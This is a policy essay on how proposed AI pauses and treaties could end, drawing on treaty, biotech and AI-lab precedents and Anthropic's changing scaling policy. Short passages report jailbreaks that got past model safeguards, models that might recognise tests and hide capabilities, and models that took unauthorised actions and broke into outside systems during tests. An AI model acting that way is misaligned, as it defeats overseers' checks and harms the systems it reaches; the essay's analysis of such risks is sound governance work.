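Under the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the ban would end after scientific consensus and public buy-in. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, requires consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". This is stricter than agreeing that a safe method exists, because scientists might still doubt that every company would use it. Public buy-in is a separate condition, so public opposition could keep the ban in place even after scientists were satisfied. Nobody has said who would measure either condition.

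PauseAI (2024) proposes that an international agency approve each large training run and each release, and allow the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed". The group accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* adds that nobody should press "play" before people know how to build safe AI, but that the agency should be able to approve certain training runs so that alignment researchers can keep learning. Only runs whose safety is not in doubt would qualify, which may make them less useful to the researchers.

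The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes with the longest list of conditions for lifting its restrictions. They may include an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years, established agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. World leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. If each of the first four conditions independently had a 50% chance of being met within ten years, the chance of all four being met by then would be one in 16.

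None of these conditions appears in the treaty text. The agreement has no end date, and the members meet every three years to review it. Amending it requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in force.

| Proposal | Minimum length | What would end the halt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Six months | Protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Labs and independent experts, with outside auditors |
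| 2025 statement | None | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated |
| PauseAI | None | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency |
| Scher and colleagues | None | Four suggested conditions, none in the treaty text | The Executive Council, by consensus |

Other people would end a halt for reasons unrelated to safety. Irving's company resumes if its rivals don't follow, and Lifland would resume slowly if talks with China failed. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project building superintelligence against the risk of dropping the agreement and building it themselves. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) instead describes a global pause lasting decades, during which people either work on alignment or strengthen the pause so that it can last indefinitely. If a halt ends because a rival refused to stop, the developers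 still lack the assurance they lacked at the start, and they have less time to find it.

### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked for precedents in eight treaties on weapons and the environment. None of them sets a criterion for success that would end the treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

| Treaty | Duration | Who left |
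|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a member gave two years' notice | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, now unlimited | North Korea, though many members don't accept this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States, in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1985 and 1987 | Unlimited | Nobody |
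| START, on long-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | 15 years | Nobody; it expired |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Unlimited | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Nobody |

The treaty against biological weapons doesn't need conditions for ending the ban, because nobody hopes the weapons will one day be safe enough to use. But most people who want to halt AI want its benefits later. The closest precedents are agreements that limited things their members still valued, such as battleships and missile defences. Those agreements ended because a member withdrew or they expired.

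A treaty could omit an exit clause, as the United Nations Charter does. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties could then end the agreement only by unanimous consent. A single country could leave only in narrow circumstances, such as a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify, but suggests that one likely case is a country outside the agreement getting close to building more advanced AI than the members have.

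### Four tests for a condition

Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition. It should be accurate, meaning that it is met only if people have dealt with the danger, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper. It should be verifiable, meaning that there is no doubt about whether it has been met. It should preserve sovereignty, meaning that a country can still act if its own view of the risks changes, because a country that feels trapped may cheat. It should also have precedent in an agreement that worked, because governments trust such conditions more.

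There is a tradeoff between how accurately a condition for resuming reflects safety and how easily it can be verified. Anyone can confirm that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI is safe. Requiring that AI be safe addresses what people want to know, but it is much harder to verify.

Finke's ranking puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. It assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. He grades seven types of condition:

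| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
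| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, for example with cyberattacks or job losses. It is the only type that gets a high grade for accuracy, and Finke says how to measure it is an open problem.

The medium grade for an absence of incidents looks generous. If the halt works, only permitted systems are in use, so a year without incidents provides little evidence about the forbidden ones. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause incidents on purpose. Finke cites a repository that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, more than half of them caused by malicious actors, so a requirement of zero incidents might never be met.

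A global AI project would remove some of the pressure to race, but it would still need its own rule for when to go ahead. If the agreement required one particular country to join, that country could keep the halt going by staying out.

Some limits might not need a condition for relaxing them. A cap on computing power is only an indirect measure of danger, so somebody has to decide when to raise it. A ban on systems that can copy themselves without human help would target the danger directly and could stay in place permanently. Finke doubts that anyone can yet define such capabilities precisely enough to stop companies from finding loopholes.

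### Two conditions worked through

One condition Finke sketches, but does not recommend, is that a system withstand a fixed amount of adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave. The idea draws on Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested filters meant to block harmful requests. Testers spent about 3,000 hours looking for ways past the filters. Many got harmful answers to some of the ten test questions, but none got past the filters on all ten. After Anthropic opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

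Suppose governments agreed to raise the cap once a sufficiently capable system gave no harmful answer during 3,000 hours of expert attack. By the formula for failure-free testing, a pass would show with 95% confidence that attackers succeed less than once per 1,000 hours on average. If people then spent 100,000 hours a week attacking the released system, they could still succeed up to 100 times a week.

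Developers could also pass the test with a system that isn't safe enough. A system that fails on average once every 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 hours by luck. If its developer submits 20 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Training the system on the testers' favourite tricks would also raise its chance of passing. And a system that refuses every request for a weapon might still pursue goals of its own, which this test is not designed to detect.

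Stricter officials might demand 3 million hours without a failure. A system that is a thousand times harder to attack, and fails on average once in a million hours, would still pass only 5% of the time. AI testers could do that much testing, but better testers find more faults per hour, so the same requirement would get harder to meet every year.

Expert consensus avoids this problem because it is harder for a developer to tune a system to a panel's judgement. But companies employ many of the leading experts, and whoever decides which experts count can strongly influence the answer. The voting rule matters as well. Strong evidence might give each of 20 experts a 95% chance of accepting it. If they judge independently, all 20 will accept it only 36% of the time, but at least 18 will accept it 92% of the time. A unanimous rule would therefore usually prolong a halt that should end. A looser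 rule would not protect against a shared mistake, such as everyone relying on a test that the model recognises.

The question put to the panel also matters. Finke considers asking how much more likely human extinction would be over the next 25 years without the agreement than with it. Governments might reject the answer because they care more about unemployment than the experts do, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts. They could instead list specific problems for researchers to solve, as the Clay Mathematics Institute did with its Millennium Prize Problems, and ask the panel only to check the solutions. Solutions would be easier to judge, but the list might omit the problem that turned out to matter most.

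### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends imposing the limits first and writing the conditions later, because nobody can write a good condition yet. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, and would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

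Finke models the proposal on the ozone treaties. Countries signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, before they knew which restrictions they needed, and added restrictions in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would put the restrictions first because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

Finke's plan is weak at the end of the fifth year, because the signatories must also agree to any extension. The country keenest to resume could reject the conditions, refuse the extension and let the agreement lapse. Finke suggests the drafters could let some signatories decide for all, but a powerful country might then decline to sign. He wants the governments, rather than the new organisation, to have the last word because he expects them to differ about the risks and fears conditions that are too lax or too strict.

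A country could also leave early, with four months' notice, by citing extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the members could respond in time if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. He would drop the clause if no such country existed. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. That would make leaving far less dangerous, but governments might be reluctant to sign on those terms.

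Deferring the conditions is also risky. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", stopping further progress, from "green-lighting", approving the next step once it is safe enough. Green-lighting is harder internationally, because countries may have to share algorithms and other secrets with the people who judge safety. Governments could start with red-lighting alone, but if they can't hold the halt for long, they will soon need a way to approve the next step. This is a reason to set up Finke's organisation on the first day.

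Companies' safety policies name safeguards they require before releasing a model. Finke also wants companies to say, before any treaty exists, which safeguards would be enough, because a halt can end only when a sufficient condition is met.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists have twice stopped a line of biological research over safety and later resumed it, so both cases help in judging Finke's plan. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would add DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. Researchers usually worked with *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and feared that a new strain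 might escape and spread.

Under the letter, the deferral would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The second condition allowed them to resume without knowing how dangerous the work was.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss how halted research on recombinant DNA could resume. They still could not measure the danger, so they matched the precautions to their best guess at it. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed special rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it funded.

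The Asilomar conference recommended precautions for research whose risks were uncertain, and later experiments largely resolved that uncertainty. In the late 1970s two NIH scientists, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little special approval.

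Scientists had decided for everyone that recombinant DNA research could resume, and some of their neighbours objected. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The city sought public agreement through a panel of ordinary residents, which studied the question for a few months and concluded that the work could go ahead with some extra precautions.

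The Future of Life Institute cites the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent for pausing AI. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop, agree on rules and start again within about two years. But few of those researchers had products to sell, and the halt covered only a few kinds of experiment. The precautions, such as using weakened bacteria, were also easier to test than AI safeguards, because an AI system might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

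### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, often to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The following January, flu researchers announced a voluntary pause of 60 days. They ended it themselves after a year, saying they had explained the benefits of the work and given governments time to review their rules.

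In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding new projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It also asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily. The funding pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. Officials could meet that condition without showing that the research was safe.

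A national advisory board studied a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages and concluded in 2016 that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after its parent department had set up a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals individually. During the pause, NIH exempted some of the projects it had stopped, and laboratories that were abroad or privately funded could continue their work.

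The procedure was a way to manage the doubt about whether the knowledge was worth the risk of starting a pandemic, but the doubt remained. The argument returned more strongly after COVID-19. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at least until officials had written a stricter policy. They missed the 120-day deadline for writing it.

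Ending either of the pauses that Washington ordered depended on a policy that officials had yet to write, and Finke's agreement would work the same way. Officials can take three years over such a policy, or miss their deadline, for reasons unrelated to safety. They can also finish it without learning anything new about the danger. For AI, the organisation would need instructions to specify what evidence developers must produce, not only which committee will read it.

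### Would a pause ever end?

Bostrom's worst case is that governments impose a moratorium they present as brief, to let safety research and society catch up, and it then becomes a permanent ban. Governments could do this without openly deciding to, by repeatedly extending the moratorium. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* supports this worry by citing the bans on human cloning and on editing the genes that people pass to their children, which may never end unless they become impossible to enforce. A footnote in the 2023 letter lists both among the technologies that society has "hit pause on".

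Those bans can sometimes be relaxed. British law had forbidden doctors to use embryos with altered inherited DNA in fertility treatment. Some women carry faults in the small amount of DNA outside the cell's nucleus, and their children can die young. Doctors proposed replacing that DNA with a donor's. A panel of scientists reviewed the evidence several times, the regulator consulted the public, and Parliament allowed the procedure in 2015. Doctors reported the first eight births in 2025. The approval process came close to meeting the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, though for a narrow treatment whose failure would harm one family at a time.

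The economic argument that a halt would become permanent comes from wolajacy, who says that investors driven away by a pause will be hard to win back, so a pause probably means an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up. But chips would keep improving, as the essay accepts, which would make it cheaper to restart. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. A training run that costs $1 billion when the halt begins would cost about $60 million ten years later, so a developer would need much less money from investors. PauseAI expects that potentially superintelligent models will one day cost a few thousand dollars to train. If that is right, a very long halt is more likely to fail because governments can't enforce it than to last because nobody wants to end it. But wolajacy's worry is stronger if the halt also stops progress in chips,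 as PauseAI favours.

Grace finds it strange to worry that a halt would become permanent, and adds that regulating AI too little would do far more harm than regulating it too much. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is. For someone who puts the likelihood near zero, even a small chance of losing AI's benefits for decades is a serious drawback.

A fixed end date encourages companies to wait out the halt, though it seems to address the worry that the halt would be permanent. Finke points out that developers who expect the agreement to lapse will spend the time preparing, and that everyone with a stake in the decision can time their lobbying to the date. The effect could be large. If chips improved at the supposed rate and the computation needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a dollar would buy about 970 times as much effective training after five years (4 ×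 3⁵). Removing the cap all at once would let developers use that whole increase immediately. Raising it in steps, with tests after each, would at least give them some practice on systems slightly beyond the ones they know.

The most important question is what happens if the deadline arrives and the parties disagree. If the agreement lapses, a party that wants to resume only has to wait. The Scher draft would instead continue the agreement, so a party that wants to keep the halt could do so by refusing to end it. Someone who supports the halt because assurance is missing should prefer this, since reaching a deadline doesn't provide assurance. Finke accepts the risk of a lapse partly because he doubts that governments would honour an agreement they could not leave.

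The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a compromise. It let a majority of its members decide, 25 years after it took effect, whether to extend it, so no single country could end it by holding out. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. That outcome will alarm people who fear a permanent halt and encourage those who fear that a halt would collapse at its deadline.

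## What AI developers did when required safeguards were out of reach

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, partly because it expected to face requirements that no company could meet alone. Nine months later it delayed training a new model anyway, because its safeguards were not yet good enough.

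### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy from if-then commitments that tie particular safeguards to particular capabilities. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, substantially help somebody make a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about such models.

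When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it said the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, likewise describes a commitment to pause development and deployment. The policy's 2024 version added that if Anthropic could not put even interim safeguards in place, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

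The promise always had exceptions. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. A footnote in the 2024 version added a much broader exception, which an ordinary competitor could trigger. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's board could also amend the policy at any time, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps to choose the board.

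### Requirements that changed before 2026

One requirement of Anthropic's first policy proved out of reach within a year. The policy called for a safety margin in testing, so that a model would set off a warning well before it became dangerous. Anthropic set the margin at a sixfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as more chips. When Anthropic reviewed the first year, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to show this margin, and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. The October 2024 version replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates.

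The same review found that one round of tests had finished three days late, so the new version allowed six months between rounds instead of three. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse, which is probably true. The review also found that some tests had skipped basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and Anthropic promised to track such gaps.

In March 2025 Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop thieves from copying a model. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders and by anyone a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

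The company made the change because, at that level, it mainly feared that large numbers of people would get hold of a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards, than through theft by one of a few skilled employees. That is a sensible argument about biological weapons. But the company was about to be judged by the standard it was editing, and an outsider could not easily tell whether it was correcting a mistake or making the standard easier to meet.

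| Version | Date | Main change to what Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | No fixed sixfold margin; safeguards may fall if a rival goes ahead without them |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No need to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Hardest requirements become recommendations for the whole industry |
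| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research |

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

In a post explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed it to build filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It added that ASL-3 had turned out to be affordable and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But it gave three reasons why the structure would not work at higher levels.

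The first was that thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had described a similar difficulty with automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it wanted.

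Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when this ambiguity left it unsure. It complained that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the risk and help once models reached dangerous levels. Governments had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had made little progress in Washington.

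The third was that a single company could not meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights in which the research organisation RAND called its strictest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

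Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. This is an unusually clear admission that the original standard was too hard to meet. The company kept most of the standard's content but changed who was responsible for meeting it. It made this change in advance, saying in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals carried on, had not yet arisen.

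### What replaced it

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do in one column, and what it recommends to the whole industry in another. The two columns differ most for models that could automate AI research. For these, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the model's goals are not dangerous and that nobody, including hackers backed by leading states, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Even the chief executive should not be able to get round the controls. Anthropic itself promises to research better security, keep and analyse records of all important AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish reports. It says that, acting alone, it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

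Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with public but non-binding goals, and a risk report every three to six months. In principle, it tries not to weaken a goal just because it can't achieve it. One goal was to find jailbreaks with its own methods at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. That is a point in favour of setting achievable goals, although the company judged its own success.

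Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay if necessary to meet that requirement, as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions or wait until it can match them.

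### Pausing, using the exception, or dropping the promise

GovAI compares three options that Anthropic had. Keeping the promise and pausing when the time came would have lost the company its place at the frontier. Keeping it and invoking the exception about rivals would have preserved the promise for longer, but Anthropic would then have made the decision late, with a valuable model waiting and a lot of room to interpret the evidence. By dropping the promise openly, Anthropic told everyone in advance not to rely on it.

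The second and third options both let Anthropic continue when its rivals are reckless, but they differ when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause unless a competitor was passing the threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under the new one, it may continue unless it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or that all of them are being careful. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to decide which situation it is in. In those cases, the new policy lets it continue where the old one would have required a pause.

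Holden Karnofsky, who favoured if-then commitments in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, defended the change. He said he was enthusiastic about the new policy rather than reluctantly resigned to it. He thought the old one had done some things very well but also had perverse effects that would have grown with AI's capabilities, and he did not believe either version could keep the risk low as long as it was voluntary. One such effect might be that when a threshold forces a company to stop, its staff are under pressure to find that the model has not quite reached it, or that the safeguards are just good enough. A company has less reason to fool itself about the danger if it can continue either way.

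People have less reason to hide problems when a rule has no consequences. That is an advantage, but the same argument would apply to almost any rule. A restaurant has less reason to hide mice from an inspector who can't close it, but customers would still prefer an inspector who can.

Mowshowitz treated the rewrite mainly as a matter of trust. In his view, if a company can withdraw its most important promise before keeping it requires much sacrifice, outsiders should trust the next one less. Karnofsky's side can answer that Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and had published its procedure for changing it. Anthropic broke no contract, but a promise to pause is useful only if people believe the company will keep it when pausing is expensive.

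Yudkowsky's dialogue about delivery drones suggests a different criticism. In it, Coral argues that relaxing a rule does not stop thieves from robbing the drones. Likewise, if a model needs SL5 security because hostile states will try to steal it, calling SL5 an industry recommendation does not make the model harder to steal. Anthropic would reply that pausing would not stop the theft of other companies' models.

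### Testing the argument from marginal risk

That reply relies on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's system adds to the risk from others' systems. Anthropic's first policies aimed to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable. Since February it has been able to justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to an existing danger. When it does, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. The company also promises to disclose when its models pose significant absolute risks.

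How good the argument is depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a terrorist wants help making a weapon and can already get it from a rival's model. One more model that gives the same help adds almost nothing. Misalignment works differently, because each new superintelligence would be another system that could go wrong. If other developers' systems together have a chance R of causing a catastrophe, and one more system has an independent chance p, that system adds:

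p × (1 − R)

With R at 10% and p at 2%, the new system adds 1.8 percentage points of risk, close to the 2 points it would add if it were the only one. The argument works for some kinds of misuse but hardly lowers the estimate for misalignment. It lowers that estimate substantially only when R is very large, and a very large R is a poor reason to feel reassured.

Even for misuse, every company can make the argument at once. Suppose five companies sell models that would help the terrorist equally well, and he needs only one. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change nothing, because the other four would carry on. Yet if all five stopped, he would get no help. Anthropic's definition covers the risks "unavoidably posed" by other systems, and this risk is unavoidable only for a company acting alone. Anthropic recognises this when it asks for regulation of the whole industry.

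A developer can also add risk beyond that of its own system by making its rivals hurry. Amodei admits in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic more than makes up for this because competitors copy its good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this but points out that Anthropic sets off a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. He also considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, getting everyone to copy them is not worth the extra speed.

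In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley put Anthropic's case for continuing in numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when anybody else does, then stopping alone is a bad choice. But Anthropic might stay in the race and still not get there first. Suppose it would get there first 40% of the time. The chance of a good outcome is then 68% if it stays (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60) and 60% if it stops. If its presence also makes everyone rush, and that lowers each developer's chance of a good outcome by ten points, the chance with Anthropic in the race falls to 58%, and stopping is slightly better. A modest change in one guess reverses the decision, and no one has measured any of these figures.

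### Changes since February

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. After readers asked about the policy's rewrite, Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It now says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment requires a pause, which commits the company to considering a pause but not to carrying one out.

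Several changes strengthened outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review and must approve the reviewers, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic only had to consult it. Anthropic must also disclose any redactions to the public report. However, it used to share the complete report with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. Since July it has promised to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with a few redactions. Anthropic says some details have become too sensitive to share so widely.

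In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The earlier wording covered models that could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording lowers the level of damage to that of COVID-19 or worse, but requires that the model be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Some models would cross the new threshold earlier than the old one, and others later.

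The July change to the threshold for automated AI research is easier to judge. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the speed, it would grow 81-fold in a year, the equivalent of two normal years (9 × 9).

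Suppose that without AI, human researchers would manage only threefold growth next year because the easy improvements had run out, and that AI keeps growth at ninefold. AI would have doubled the speed of progress, since ninefold growth is two threefold gains in a row, but under the July wording the company would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, not progress at a constant speed. That is fair, but the threshold also determines when a redacted risk report needs an outside review and when the promises about rivals begin to apply, so narrowing it postpones both.

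By October, METR's reviewers had found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Just before the company's stock market debut in November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The 2023 version of the policy required Anthropic to pause if it crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. Version 3.4 requires a delay only if the company also knows that it is well ahead of its rivals or that all of them are being careful.

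### What other developers promised

In April 2025, six months after Anthropic's footnote about rivals, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition requires very little if the rival has no safeguards.

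Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that some safeguards would do society little good unless all the relevant companies adopted them. It described these safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic did the same a year later.

Meta promised in its 2025 framework to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk if the company could not reduce the risk. But a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so the promise would not apply if a rival's model already made the attack possible. Meta therefore did not need a separate exception for risks that rivals' models already posed.

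Elon Musk's xAI set numerical limits that it could meet. Its 2025 framework allowed it to deploy a model that lied in fewer than half of cases in a test of honesty under pressure. This limit is easy to verify, but few people would call a model safe for meeting it.

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues published a study grading the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. One criterion was whether the company had committed to stop if it could not put the required controls in place. Four companies scored 50% on it, and the other eight scored 25% or less. The study included Anthropic's old policy, which the company rewrote two months later, so the industry's promises to stop were already weak before that change.

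Amodei says the White House's September Accord on Super Intelligence encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. But none of the accord's reported terms requires a company to stop if an outside evaluation goes badly.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

Companies repeatedly held models back in 2026, although these documents suggest they never would. In April Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers with similar tools exploited them. On 9 June the company released two versions of a newer model. It released Claude Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and offered Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

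Three days later the American government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models, after Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that the government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. Anthropic restored access to both on 1 July, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. The episode shows that a safeguard can seem good enough to its developer and still fail within days.

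Companies have also interrupted training. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that models including Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during tests. It then paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI.

These cases differ in what happens to the safety standard and in who still faces the danger:

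| Response to a missing safeguard | Example | What happens to the safety standard | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the standard | Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, 2025 | It becomes easier to meet | All customers |
| Make it conditional on rivals | OpenAI's clause, 2025; Anthropic's version 3.0 | It may give way if rivals are careless | All customers |
| Restrict the release | Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | It stays the same for general use | The company and chosen partners |
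| Delay the training | Anthropic's next model, 2026 | It stays the same or rises | Nobody yet |

Restricting a release comes closest to refusing to build, since the company accepts that it cannot yet meet the standard for ordinary customers. But restricting a release would not have prevented the July incidents, because the models broke into outside systems during the company's own tests.

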